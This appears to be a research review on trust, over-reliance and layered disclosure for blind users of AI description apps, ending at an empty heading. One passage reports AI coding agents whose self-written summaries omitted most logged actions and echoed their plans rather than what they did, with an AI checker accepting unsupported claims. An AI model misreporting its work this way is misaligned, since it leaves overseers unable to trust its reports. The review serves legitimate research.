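# Does layered disclosure reduce over-reliance on AI assistants among people who cannot check them?

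## Trust, reliance and users who cannot check

Many blind people use AI applications to find out what is in front of them. With Be My AI or Seeing AI, two widely used ones, a person photographs an object with a phone, hears a description and can then ask questions about it. People ask, for example, which medicine bottle they are holding and how strong the tablets are. If the answer is 200 milligrams but the figure on the label is 100, a blind person cannot see the difference. Some researchers have suggested giving such users information in layers, with a short message first and more detail later or on request, in the hope that they would act on fewer wrong answers and still benefit from the right ones.

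In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026), 20 blind and low-vision people used an app that ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and kept a diary for two weeks. When participants asked the app to read text or graphics, 54 of its 156 answers (34.6%) contained something false. The errors were hard to notice, and one example was a dose of 100 milligrams read as 200. Newer models may well misread fewer labels. Participants still rated the app's trustworthiness at 3.76 out of 5 on average, and the low ratings came mostly from people who had found an error straight away, by acting on the answer or by asking someone who could see. One man asked whether there was blue mould on his cheese, and the app found none, but a friend standing nearby saw the mould. He might well have given that answer a good rating if the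 friend had not been there.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Suppose a woman alone in her kitchen asks an app about a medicine bottle. She is uncertain because she can't see the label, and vulnerable because a wrong dose could hurt her. Her trust is her expectation that the app will help her. Reliance is behaviour that an onlooker could record, such as swallowing the number of tablets that the app's answer implies.

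She over-relies if she acts on a wrong answer and under-relies if she rejects a right one. Lee and See call these failures "misuse" and "disuse". If she under-relies, she might miss a dose she needed or ring her sister unnecessarily. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) also treat over-reliance as a behaviour rather than a feeling.

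The distinction matters because trust, as Lee and See put it, "guides, but does not completely determine" reliance. The woman may distrust the app but use it because nobody else is at home, or trust it but not use it because lining up the photograph takes too long. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, concludes that ratings of trust do not show whether people rely on the right advice. The gap between trust and reliance could be especially wide for people who often have no alternative. In *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (Ma, Gomez and colleagues, 2025), blind passengers interviewed about driverless cars spoke of a "faith" that came from depending on others every day.

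### Less trust and better-placed trust

Making people trust AI less can reduce over-reliance, but it can also lead them to reject correct answers. Suppose an assistant reads 100 labels and gets 80 right. A user who acts on every answer acts on 20 wrong ones. Suppose she then sees a general warning that the assistant can make mistakes, with no indication of where, and she rejects half the answers without knowing which are wrong. She now acts on about 10 wrong answers, so her over-reliance has halved, but she has also rejected about 40 right ones.

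A second user gets a case-specific signal, which marks particular answers as doubtful. He rejects 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 5 of the 80 right ones. He trusts the assistant more often than the warned user does, and he accepts far fewer wrong answers and rejects far fewer right ones.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, have a measure that captures this:

appropriate reliance ratio = (share of good advice followed) ÷ (share of bad advice followed)

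The user who accepts everything follows 100% of both the right and the wrong answers, which gives a ratio of 1. The warned user follows 50% of both, so the ratio is also 1. A ratio of 1 means that whether a person follows the advice doesn't depend on whether it is right. The user with the signal follows 94% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones, which gives a ratio of 3.75.

Bo and colleagues tested three remedies on 400 people, who answered hard logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated the number of beans in photographed jars. Participants answered on their own, then saw advice from GPT-4o, some of it deliberately bad, and answered again. One group saw a general warning under the advice that began "Remember to verify this information". Another saw coloured highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. A third got advice that argued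 for an answer without stating it, so they had to work it out. On the logic questions, the highlighting and the unstated answer both led people to reject more bad advice. People also seem to have followed less of the good advice, though that drop was not statistically significant, and the balance between the two did not reliably improve. None of the three remedies improved that balance on the jars.

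The plain warning did improve the ratio on the logic questions, which one would not expect from the invented numbers above. The reason may be that people can act on the warning there, since someone told to verify an answer to a logic puzzle can reread the puzzle. The same warning did not improve the ratio on the jars, where people cannot count beans hidden behind other beans. This explanation is a guess, because the two tasks differ in other ways. If it is right, "please verify" is weak advice for a blind person who needs to know what a label says.

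Under-reliance also deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a designer who looks only at over-reliance can miss the more frequent error. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports an experiment in which teams of people answered questions with help from AI systems. The teams failed to use correct help 3.9% of the times it could have corrected them, and wrong help misled them 1.7% of the times they had started out right.

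### Reasons a person may be unable to check

A user who cannot check an AI assistant's output has no direct way, at the time of use, to compare it with what it describes. Blindness is only one possible reason, and how much another person can help depends on the reason.

The woman cannot see the medicine label, but any sighted person could check it for her in a moment. The difficulty is getting that help. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues list availability, training and privacy as persistent problems with human helpers, and 91 of their 551 diary entries (16.5%) contained sensitive material such as medical or financial details. People who ask for help can also feel like a burden. One of Ma and colleagues' participants said of having to rely on sighted people for lifts, "I feel like, you know, too much."

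Blind people who use AI limit how often they ask sighted people for help. *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) found that they planned ahead to involve a trusted sighted person when the risk was high, and otherwise asked when it was convenient. One participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) said, "If it's medicine, I am not going to trust the AI 100%."

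Blind people can check a machine's answers without a sighted helper, though the methods have drawbacks. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026), a paper on a touch-and-sound map, lists testing the machine on something one already knows, using another sense and running a second device. In *Say It My Way* (Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the 11 blind users of Be My AI preferred to check things like medication labels with a sighted person or by comparing several AI tools. Comparing tools is less reliable than it seems, because two systems can make the same mistake. When both AI systems in *AI, Take the Wheel* agreed on a wrong answer, the teams gave up a correct answer of their own more than 10% of the time. *Assistive technology use in domestic activities by people who are blind* (2023) describes a more reliable method, in which the pharmacy attaches a tag to the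 bottle and an app uses it to read the label's contents aloud. No one has to interpret a photograph, but the method only works if the pharmacy has already attached the tag.

Someone who doesn't know Spanish similarly can't tell whether a Spanish translation is right, even though they can see every word. A bilingual friend or a professional translator can check it, but that means asking a favour or paying a fee, waiting, and showing someone else what may be a private letter. A machine can help by translating the Spanish back into English for the user to compare with the original. In *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025), people deciding whether a translation was safe to give to a neighbour made better decisions when they had back-translations. Highlighting the suspected errors did not significantly help them.

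Lack of expertise is harder to notice in oneself. A patient who reads an assistant's account of how two drugs interact understands the sentences and may feel that she has checked them. A pharmacist could check them, if the patient can reach one and realises that she should. Raees and Papangelis note that people without expertise tend to rely more on AI advice, especially as tasks get more complex. Knowledge can also make up for a missing sense. A blind participant in *More Than Just Access* (2026) caught an AI system's error in a measurement because they knew the subject, even though the system gave no hint of uncertainty. In the same way, a woman who remembers that her doctor prescribed 100 milligrams will question an answer of "200".

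When users can't check an answer because they lack time, asking someone else mostly makes things worse, because asking also takes time. It helps only if the other person is already there and knows the answer. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that skilled professionals also accept plausible errors, especially when they lack the time or resources to evaluate an output.

Sometimes a user cannot check an assistant's answer because the fact does not exist yet. If an assistant predicts that a rash will clear up within a week, a dermatologist can offer a better-informed prediction, but nobody can compare the assistant's prediction with the outcome until the week is over. In the meantime, a user can look at how often such predictions have come true, if anyone has kept a record. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a related difficulty with life choices and ethical judgements, where no clear standard of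 a correct answer exists, so over-reliance is harder to detect.

People can also face several of these obstacles at once. A blind traveller with a foreign medicine and a bus to catch faces three, and a sighted passer-by can make up only for the lack of sight.

### What "layered" can mean

Layered disclosure means giving people a short message they can act on, then further detail later or on request. Writers use "layered" for at least three different arrangements, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

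For Ma and colleagues, the layers are the needs that information serves. Their passengers cared first about safety (are the doors locked?), then about staying oriented during the ride, and then about having a say in decisions such as a change of route. Each layer is a different subject, and a system could cover each one in a single sentence.

In Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues' study, the layers differ in how much detail they give. Participants wanted an overview first and a way to ask for more. After struggling to get a long restaurant menu read out in full, one suggested that the app list the sections and then ask which one she wanted. Another imagined a "hurry" button for days when "no stain" is all he needs to hear about his shirt.

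Layers can also separate kinds of information: what the system did, why, and how uncertain the result is. For the medicine bottle, the first layer might be "200 milligrams". The second could identify the line under the drug's name as the source of that figure. The third could add that glare covers the first digit, which might be a 1, and only this layer gives the woman a reason to stop.

An app can therefore give more detail without protecting its user any better. If a user asks for more about a label the app has misread, it may add the colour of the cap and the name of the manufacturer, and repeat the wrong dose. In the diary study, about 92% of the app's opening descriptions, which the researchers had limited to one sentence, contained nothing false. Of the follow-up questions that the photographs could answer, 22.2% got a reply with false information in it. People ask about harder things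 in follow-up questions, so the comparison isn't a fair test of layering. Even so, the deeper layer was less reliable, and people used it to ask about doses and cooking times.

### The question and how to measure an answer

The question is whether layered information about an assistant's output helps people who cannot check that output when they use it. It helps if they act on fewer wrong outputs than they would with no such information, or with all of it at once, and still act on the right ones. Without the all-at-once comparison, a study can show that the information helped but not that the layering did.

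To answer the question, a study would have to record four things:

- Errors acted on, as a share of all the wrong outputs a person received. The researchers have to know which outputs were wrong, even though the participants don't.
- Correct outputs rejected, as a share of all the right ones.
- Time, including the time people spend listening. Bo and colleagues timed their participants and found that advice with an unstated answer took significantly longer to use.
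- Help sought, from a person or from another device, and whether the output in question was wrong. A call to a sighted friend about a misread dose is a success for the disclosure. The same call about a correct dose is a cost.

Asking people how it went is not enough, because they would blame themselves for some of the system's mistakes. The participants in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* often attributed small errors to their own camera work.

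The usual experimental design also suits these users poorly. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's advice, and several standard measures depend on whether people then change that answer. Someone who can't see a label has no first answer to change, or only a guess. Researchers can still record whether people end up following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, as 10 of the 22 studies did, but they can't tell from this whether a person recognised an error or got lucky.

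Researchers also cannot ethically run the most direct test with real medicine, which would be to give patients wrong doses and see whether they take them. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues responsibly told their participants not to base any critical decision on the app alone. As a result, the participants' diaries can show how often the answers were wrong, but not how often people would have acted on them.

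## Lee and See's account of appropriate trust

Many of the terms researchers use to discuss over-reliance come from Lee and See's 2004 review. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, credit it with the first model of how calibration, resolution and a machine's capability fit together. The studies behind that model involved pilots, ships' crews, drivers and, often, volunteers running simulated factories. These people could usually see how well the machine was working from a gauge, the road or the finished product. A blind woman asking an app about a medicine bottle often can't tell whether its answer is right, so some of the model may not apply to her.

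### From belief to behaviour

Lee and See describe four steps, which they take from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. A person forms beliefs about a machine from experience or from what other people say. These beliefs produce an attitude, which is trust. Trust contributes to an intention to rely on the machine, and that intention may or may not lead to behaviour.

Suppose the woman has used her app for a year and a friend has praised it. She believes it reads labels well, and she feels comfortable relying on it. She decides to ask it about her tablets tonight, and then she takes the dose it reads out. Workload, perceived risk, effort and self-confidence can keep trust from leading to an intention to rely on the app. She might trust it and still decide to ring her sister, because a mistake with this drug would be dangerous. Lack of time can keep an intention from leading to behaviour,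 for example if her lift arrives before she has photographed the label.

Reliance depends a good deal on self-confidence. In the studies that Lee and See reviewed, people tended to take manual control when they were sure of themselves and distrusted the machine, and to rely on the machine when they doubted themselves. Drivers in a familiar city also lost more trust in a car navigation aid after it made errors than drivers in an unfamiliar city did. Someone who can't see a label has little reason to be confident of reading it unaided, so she may rely on the app even if she only half trusts it.

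Information from the app affects beliefs, the first step in this chain, but its effect can weaken before it reaches behaviour. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people calibrate their confidence in its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

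Poor calibration means trusting a machine too much or too little for what it can do. Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who trusted an automated navigation system too much and failed to step in when it malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See also describe paper-mill operators who trusted automated controllers too little and rejected them, losing much of the controllers' benefit.

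Poor resolution means that large differences in capability make only small differences to trust. For example, an update might raise the share of labels the app reads correctly from 60% to 95%, while the woman's trust rises only from 70 to 73 on a scale of 100.

Functional specificity concerns which part of a machine a person trusts. Suppose the app reads 95% of printed labels correctly but only 35% of handwritten ones, and three-quarters of the labels she photographs are printed. The app is then right 80% of the time overall. If she expects that rate for every label, her calibration looks perfect overall, but she trusts the app far too much on handwriting and somewhat too little on print. Telling her that the app is 80% accurate would not correct either error.

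Temporal specificity is the degree to which a person's trust changes with the app's reliability from moment to moment. The same app might read the same bottle well by daylight and badly under a kitchen lamp that throws glare on the label. If she trusts it equally both times, her trust has low temporal specificity. Knowing the app's average accuracy for the month won't help her judge tonight's reading.

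People can trust one part of a machine and distrust another when the parts are visibly separate. In Muir and Moray's *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), volunteers supervised a simulated process plant. Their distrust in one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component. What counts as a component is less obvious in an AI assistant, which may read print, guess at handwriting and explain drug interactions in the same voice. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a paper on students using a general-purpose AI agent, cites evidence that people carry expectations from one task to the next and revise them cautiously. It infers that early experiences may have an outsized effect on what people later delegate.

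### What trust rests on

The information that supports trust comes in three kinds, according to Lee and See:

- Performance is what the machine does, including its record so far. The app has read the woman's last 20 labels correctly.
- Process is how the machine works, and whether its method suits the situation. The app guesses at characters that glare has hidden.
- Purpose is why the designers built it, and whether someone is using it for that. They built the app to describe rooms and streets, not to identify medicines.

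People also infer one kind of information from another. A user who knows that the app guesses at hidden characters can work out that it will do badly under a bright lamp, even if she has never caught an error. Such inferences could help someone who can't observe performance. Trust also tends to be steadier when it rests on several kinds of information rather than one.

People take in the information in three ways. They may reason analytically, for example by estimating how often the app is right. They may judge by analogy, putting the app in a category ("it's made by a big company") or going by its reputation. Or they may respond emotionally, for example by feeling uneasy when an answer doesn't fit what they expected. Lee and See think feeling influences reasoning more than the reverse.

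Lee and See therefore warn that "availability of information alone will not ensure appropriate trust". People have to analyse an accuracy figure, and a warm, fluent voice may affect their trust more. Several of the studies they cite found that trust depended on things with no clear link to capability. In a survey of more than 1,400 people, the credibility of websites depended heavily on features such as a physical address and photographs of the organisation. In an experiment on alarms, false alarms normally slowed people's responses, but a rumour that understated how often they occurred counteracted the slowing.

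Pilots became more likely to follow a system's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures. In layered disclosure, vivid detail in the second layer might likewise raise a user's trust in a dose that the app has misread.

### The feedback loop

Trust leads people to use a machine, using it shows them how well it works, and what they see changes their trust. Someone who distrusts a machine may stop using it and never find out that it has improved, while someone who trusts it may stop watching and miss its faults. Muir and Moray found that the more people trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. In his 1992 thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, written before his work with See, John Lee likewise found that operators looked more often at automation they distrusted.

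Small differences in initial trust can also grow. An operator who starts out slightly more trusting switches the automation on, sees it work and trusts it more, while a slightly warier operator keeps to manual control and doesn't see how the automation performs. Lee and See offer this as a reason why some people end up relying entirely on automation and others entirely on manual control.

One way to interrupt the loop is to have people do the task themselves for a while. In a flight simulation, monitoring an engine display themselves for ten minutes made people substantially better at noticing when the automation later failed. A blind user can't read a label herself, so the nearest equivalent may be to try the app now and then on a packet whose contents she already knows.

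Lee's thesis also measured how closely people's use of automation follows their attitudes. Operators of a simulated milk pasteurisation plant rated their trust and their self-confidence while choosing between manual and automatic control. A statistical model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in their use of three automatic controllers, which Lee and See report as 60% to 86%. The model combined trust with self-confidence and each operator's bias for or against automation, so trust alone did not account for that much. The percentages also measure how predictable the operators' choices were, not whether their trust was appropriate, so an operator who trusted a broken pump and kept using it would still have fitted the model well.

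The operators' trust also responded slowly to faults. The largest effect came at once, and the rest spread over later trials. Lee and See say that a first-order differential equation can describe this, and the simplest equation of that kind is:

rate of change of trust = (capability the person perceives − current trust) ÷ time constant

The time constant determines how slowly trust changes. Suppose the woman's trust stands at 90 out of 100, which is about right, and then an update cuts the app's accuracy to 50%. If her time constant is ten uses, her trust will still be about 65 after ten uses and about 55 after twenty.

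Even this assumes that she notices the errors. If she notices none, the capability she perceives and her trust both stay at 90, however long she uses the app. Trust that adjusts slowly in people who can check the app may therefore never adjust in people who can't.

Trust is also too slow to recover after a machine is repaired. People will rely on a faulty machine if they know about the fault beforehand, and a small, unpredictable fault can damage trust more than a large, constant one. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), which tests people's beliefs about an AI system across three tasks, cites earlier studies showing that such beliefs also often lag behind the system's true performance.

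### Whether faith comes first or last

Researchers have disagreed about the order in which trust develops. In 1985 the psychologist John Rempel and colleagues proposed that people in close relationships first learn to predict what a partner will do, then come to see the partner as dependable, and finally have faith that the partner will be caring in new situations. Muir expected trust in machines to grow in the same order.

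Muir and Moray's experiments gave the opposite result. Jieun Lee (2020) explains in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* that faith was the best predictor of overall trust at the start, dependability was the best predictor later, and predictability was the best at the end. The questionnaire defined faith fairly narrowly, asking how well the pump would cope with other conditions in the future.

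Lee and See reconcile the two orders by treating performance, process and purpose as kinds of information rather than stages, with trust depending on whichever kind is available. An operator new to a plant may have read what the machine is for but has hardly seen it run, so trust has to rest on purpose. Two people getting to know each other can watch what the other does long before they know much about the other's motives.

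Jieun Lee then rebuilt the pasteurisation plant in software and repeated the experiment with 12 male students. Dependability, not faith, best predicted their trust at the start and generally remained the best predictor. Dependability also came first in a driving-simulator study and a further plant experiment with engineering students. In that plant experiment, however, faith became the best predictor when students understood how all the plant's subsystems worked.

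Early faith therefore looks less like a general rule than it did in 2004, though the repeat experiment had only 12 students. Lee and See's explanation is compatible with the new result because it doesn't require a fixed order. This is also a weakness, since almost any order will fit the explanation unless researchers control what people know at each point. The students in the repeat experiment started with a detailed manual, which might have been expected to put purpose first, but a manual can explain which buttons to press without saying much about why the machine was built.

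For a user who can't check, the order may matter less than whether trust ever moves on. She can learn an app's purpose from an advertisement on the first day. If evidence of its performance never reaches her, her trust may still rest on the advertisement a year later. (The "faith" of Ma and colleagues' blind passengers had a different source.)

### Advice for designers

Lee and See end with advice that they call tentative. The first item is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." Much of the rest concerns what a system should disclose:

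- Show how the machine has performed in the past, and how its performance depends on the situation.
- Show intermediate results in a form that the user can understand.
- Explain the machine's purpose and range of uses in terms of the user's own goals.
- Help the user recognise which kind of situation this is, and how well the machine handles it.
- Make the machine's workings simpler.

The last item may make a machine less capable, but Lee and See think people might sometimes do better with a simpler machine because they can tell when to trust it. For example, an app that reads only the electronic tags a pharmacy attaches is useless for most things in a kitchen, but its user knows when it will work.

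Lee and See's account is not a test of layered disclosure. They do say that the amount of information should suit the time available for a decision, and that people may need separate information about a whole system and about each of its functions. Both points are compatible with a short message followed by more detail, but they do not establish what the short message should contain.

Lee and See also warn designers about speech. People may credit a machine that talks like a conversational partner with human qualities and form false expectations of it. They may also obey a spoken command when they would have questioned the same content given as information. Blind users often have no practical alternative to speech, so designers have to reduce these risks through the wording and the voice. For example, "The label appears to read 200 milligrams" is safer than "Take one tablet".

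Lee and See suggest that designers might vary how synthetic a voice sounds to calibrate trust, much as blurring an image makes people trust it less. An app could read uncertain digits in a different voice. But Lee and See also cite a study in which people trusted a system less when it mixed human and synthetic speech, so a change of voice might make the listener doubt the whole answer when only one digit was uncertain.

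### When the display is all there is

Lee and See recognise that people often can't observe automation directly and have to rely on a display. They conclude that appropriate trust depends on what the display contains and how it is presented. They quote a boiler operator, interviewed for a 1988 book, who missed the sounds, the smells and the colour of the fire that computers had taken away: "I used to listen to sounds the boiler makes".

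That operator still had several instruments, and so did the volunteers in the pasteurisation experiments. In Jieun Lee's version, which followed the original design, the pump's gauge was sometimes accurate, sometimes 10% too high and sometimes randomly wrong. The students also had a score for the milk they had successfully pasteurised, and they had to keep about 500 litres in the main vat. They had some chance of noticing when the gauge didn't match the level in the vat, whereas the woman with the medicine bottle has nothing to check the assistant's answer against.

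AI assistants add another difficulty, because the display may come from the same process as the work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, point out that researchers studying trust in automation have assumed that somebody designed the display. An AI coding agent, which edits files and runs programs for a software developer, writes its own summary of what it did. They found that in 5,851 real sessions, these summaries mentioned about one in eleven of the actions recorded in automatic logs.

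A summary can reasonably leave things out, since no developer wants to hear about every file an agent opened. More worryingly, the summaries covered about the same share of the work whether or not a person later had to correct it, so a developer couldn't take a summary that left a lot out as a sign of trouble. The further an agent had strayed from its stated plan, the more its summary tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done.

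A second AI system was also unreliable at checking the summaries. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model from October 2025 decide whether claims in the summaries matched the logs, and a person coded a sample of 99 claims by hand. The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the person found unsupported. Newer models may do better, but this one erred towards believing the agent. Developers at least have the log, but for a blind user who photographs a label, even a complete log of what the app did would not show what was printed on the bottle.

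Nobody can see trustworthiness directly. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments on trust in AI, describes an account by Schlicker and Langer in which all users infer a system's trustworthiness from cues. Sighted and blind users differ in where they can get those cues. A sighted user can compare the answer with the label, which the app did not produce, while a blind user may have only the answer's tone, its fluency and whatever the app adds about its own confidence. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) notes that cues such as interface design can strongly affect how trustworthy a system seems while having little to do with its actual qualities.

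Some useful cues come from outside the system. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) counts evidence from social, organisational and industrial processes among these, as long as it bears on whether the system deserves trust. An independent test of how often the app misreads medicine labels would qualify. Reputation is weaker evidence than it looks. If ten blind friends recommend an app, their praise has the same weakness as the woman's own good impression, because they couldn't see the labels it read either.

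Lee and See's definitions still work for users who can't check. A researcher who knows what is on the labels can measure whether a user's trust fits the app's accuracy, and whether it falls when there is glare. But the feedback loop no longer corrects mistakes, because using the app doesn't provide the necessary observations. Someone has to supply them from another source.

### Later revisions

Lee later revised the approach. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 model by Chiou and Lee that accounts for how much more collaborative machines have become. In a follow-up, *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Erin Chiou and Jessica Lee argue that giving people information to calibrate their trust will not be enough in the long run. They want machines to be "responsive", meaning able to anticipate what a person needs and respond usefully in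 varied situations.

One of their criteria is that a machine should tell the person in good time when it lacks what it needs for a task. They contrast this with demonstrating a system where it works well and leaving its limitations to the terms of use. A responsive app might tell the woman that glare is hiding part of the number, ask her to tilt the bottle, and then read the number again. This would give her a way to get a better answer as well as a reason to doubt the first one.

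The idea is at an early stage. Chiou and Jessica Lee started from a list of 15 known problems, grouped them into five criteria and were checking these against the research literature. A study with human participants was still to come. The US Department of Defense supported the project, and parts of it reflect this. Under one criterion, the machine puts shared goals, such as a commander's, above the user's own, which is hard to apply to someone using an assistant alone at home.

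Other recent papers examine whether Lee and See's model, built for pumps and autopilots, can cover chatbots. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) argues that the model only partly explains how people respond, because an assistant with a memory adapts its behaviour to its user. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) objects that existing frameworks are mostly about performance, whereas people also judge a conversational system's aims and their relationship with it. That objection applies less to Lee and See, who gave purpose and feeling large roles, than to models that treat trust as a calculation.

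*Assistant or Actor?* argues that when an AI agent sends an email or changes a file, its user has to judge whether it should have acted at all, as well as whether it acted correctly. The first question hardly came up with pumps. An agent might order the right repeat prescription without asking, for example. If the user were told only that the order was correct, they would miss what they most needed to know, which is that the agent placed it without their approval.

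Researchers are also still working out how to measure calibration. Goroza and colleagues planned an online game in which people sort shapes on a conveyor belt with help from a robot, Otto, that can handle 20%, 50% or 80% of the shapes in time. Players choose how much of the work to give Otto and rate their trust in it at every pause, so the researchers can compare trust, reliance and capability directly. But Otto's only failures are shapes it lets pass unsorted, and players can see those. To resemble a misread medicine label, the game would need Otto to sort some shapes wrongly without players seeing where they went.

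## What a disclosure must tell someone who cannot check

If a blind user can't tell from using an AI assistant when it is wrong, something else has to tell her. Designers often try to do this by having the assistant explain its answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. If that were true of all information, a disclosure could do almost nothing for someone who can't verify the answer.

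### Explanations that let people verify an answer

Fok and Weld tried to understand a run of disappointing experiments, in which researchers had hoped that a person advised by an AI system that explained itself would do better than either the person or the system alone. They list 29 combinations of study and task. In 21 of them, the explanations didn't let people verify the answer, and the person and system together did no better than the better of the two alone. In another 3, they did better together, but they also did better when people saw only the system's answers and confidence scores. In the last 5, the explanations did let people verify the answer, and the person and system did better together every time.

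The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld judged for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they did so after the studies' results had been published. The negative part of the pattern, that explanations often fail to help, has wider support. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) cites an analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations did not significantly improve the decisions.

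Fok and Weld's clearest example is a maze. An AI system draws a route to show that the maze has a way out. Finding a route takes a while, but anyone can trace the drawn one and notice if it runs through a wall. They contrast this with a system that wrongly labels a film review positive and highlights the phrases that led it to do so. Those phrases do praise the film, and only someone who reads the rest of the review finds out that the reviewer thought it was terrible.

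Whether an explanation allows verification also depends on who gets it. A sighted person who is told "The dose is on the third line, under the drug's name" can look there and check, but a blind woman holding the bottle gets a second claim that she can't check. Better explanations of this kind won't protect her and might make things worse. Fok and Weld cite studies in which simply being given an explanation raised people's trust.

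Their theory is about explanations, but they also discuss when to rely on an adviser who gives none. They suggest following whoever is more likely to be right in the case at hand. For example, experienced photographers know that automatic exposure goes wrong in snow, so they override it there without needing an explanation from the camera. A blind user could treat glare the same way if something told her it was present.

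### Signals that work without verification

Guo and colleagues hold that information can be useful without being verifiable. They measure its value by how much it improves decisions, which it can do without revealing the right answer. A statement that a system is often wrong does not verify any of its answers, but it may lead people to make better use of what they already know, such as the dose their doctor prescribed.

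They also prove that an explanation computed from a system's input and its answer adds nothing for a perfectly rational person who already has both. Real people overlook things, so it may still help them. But a blind user doesn't have the input, so a message that glare covers the first digit gives her information that a sighted user could get by looking. A good disclosure could therefore be worth more to people who can't check than to people who can.

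Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of two older experiments gives this some support. People were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews on their own, and three kinds of explanation raised their accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points. People judging whether product reviews were positive gained almost nothing, because the explanations contained little they hadn't already worked out. But one of the three explanations that helped with hotel reviews highlighted words at random and still raised accuracy by 7 points, so information probably wasn't the only cause of the gain.

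Weather forecasts are the most familiar signals that people use without verifying them. Nobody can check on Monday whether it will rain on Tuesday. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, an article for the European weather centre ECMWF, give a rule for using a forecast anyway:

take the precaution if: probability of the event > cost of the precaution ÷ loss it prevents

If a precaution is a tenth as bad as the harm it prevents, people should take it whenever the probability of the event that causes the harm is above 10%. For the woman with the medicine bottle, the event is a misread label and the precaution is asking someone who can see.

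### An invented example

Suppose an app reads 100 medicine labels for a woman who cannot see them, and gets 10 wrong. Each time she acts on a wrong reading, she suffers 8 units of harm. Asking a sighted person always catches the error, but each request counts as 1 unit of harm for the wait, the favour and the loss of privacy. These numbers are invented.

| What she does | Times she asks | Errors she acts on | Total cost |
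|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every reading | 0 | 10 | 80 |
| Asks about every reading | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Hears a general warning and asks about a random half | 50 | 5 | 90 |
| Hears a signal that flags 7 of the 10 errors and 9 of the 90 correct readings, and asks about those 16 | 16 | 3 | 40 |

The general warning halves her over-reliance but leaves her worse off than no warning. The forecasters' rule is that she should ask only if the chance of an error is above 1 in 8, or 12.5%. The chance is 10% for every reading, with or without the warning, so each time she asks, she loses 1 to avoid an average loss of 0.8. If she asks about every reading, she never acts on an error but loses the most overall.

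The signal helps because it separates doubtful readings from sound ones. Of the 16 flagged readings, 7 (44%) are wrong, compared with 3 of the other 84 (under 4%). The error rate is well above 12.5% for flagged readings and well below it for the rest, so she asks about the flagged ones and accepts the others.

Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, measures how good such a signal is for a particular user:

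value = (cost without the signal − cost with it) ÷ (cost without the signal − cost with a perfect signal)

Without the signal, her best option is to accept everything, for a loss of 80. With a perfect signal, she would ask about only the 10 errors, for a loss of 10. The actual signal leaves a loss of 40, so its value is (80 − 40) ÷ (80 − 10), or 57%.

The woman who accepts everything acts on 10 errors, but she has no better policy until she has some way to tell right readings from wrong ones. Fok and Weld would say that she relies appropriately, because they think it is fairer to judge people by their strategy than by how each case turned out. The 10 errors still hurt her, but they reflect poor information rather than poor judgement.

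Whether the signal helps depends on how bad an error is compared with asking. Suppose asking once counts as 1. If the drug is dangerous and an error counts as 40, the three errors that the signal misses add 120, and her total is 136. She would do better to ignore the signal and ask every time, for a total of 100. If she is reading soup tins and an error counts as 2, she would do slightly better to accept everything, for a total of 20, than to use the signal, for 22. This signal is worth using only when an error is between about 2.3 and 28 times as bad as asking.

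Richardson found a similar limit in real forecasts. A yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead was worth up to 40% of a perfect one to some users, but nothing to those whose precaution cost less than a fifth or more than three-fifths of the loss it guarded against. Probabilities helped a much wider range of people, because each could decide how much risk justified acting. NOAA's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts* reports the same for American forecasts. An assistant might likewise do better to say how doubtful a reading is than to give everyone the same flag, provided its grades of doubt are accurate.

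### The price of each layer

The signal saves the woman 40 over 100 readings, or 0.4 per reading. If the effort of consulting it outweighs that saving, perhaps because she has to sit through a paragraph about lighting every time, she no longer benefits from it.

Layering could reduce the burden on her. If the app shows a warning only on the 16 flagged readings and adds nothing to the other 84, she is no worse off as long as the burden of each warning is at most 2.5. But she has to know that no warning means the app checked the reading and found nothing to flag.

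Layering could also make the flag less useful. Suppose the app puts the flag in a second layer, and she opens that layer for half the readings, without knowing which ones need it. She can expect to lose 20 in total on those 50 readings and 40 on the 50 she simply accepts. That makes 60, plus the effort of opening the layer, so half the flag's benefit is lost. On these numbers, the app should show the flag in the first message and can leave the reasons for the second layer.

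### When the system judges itself

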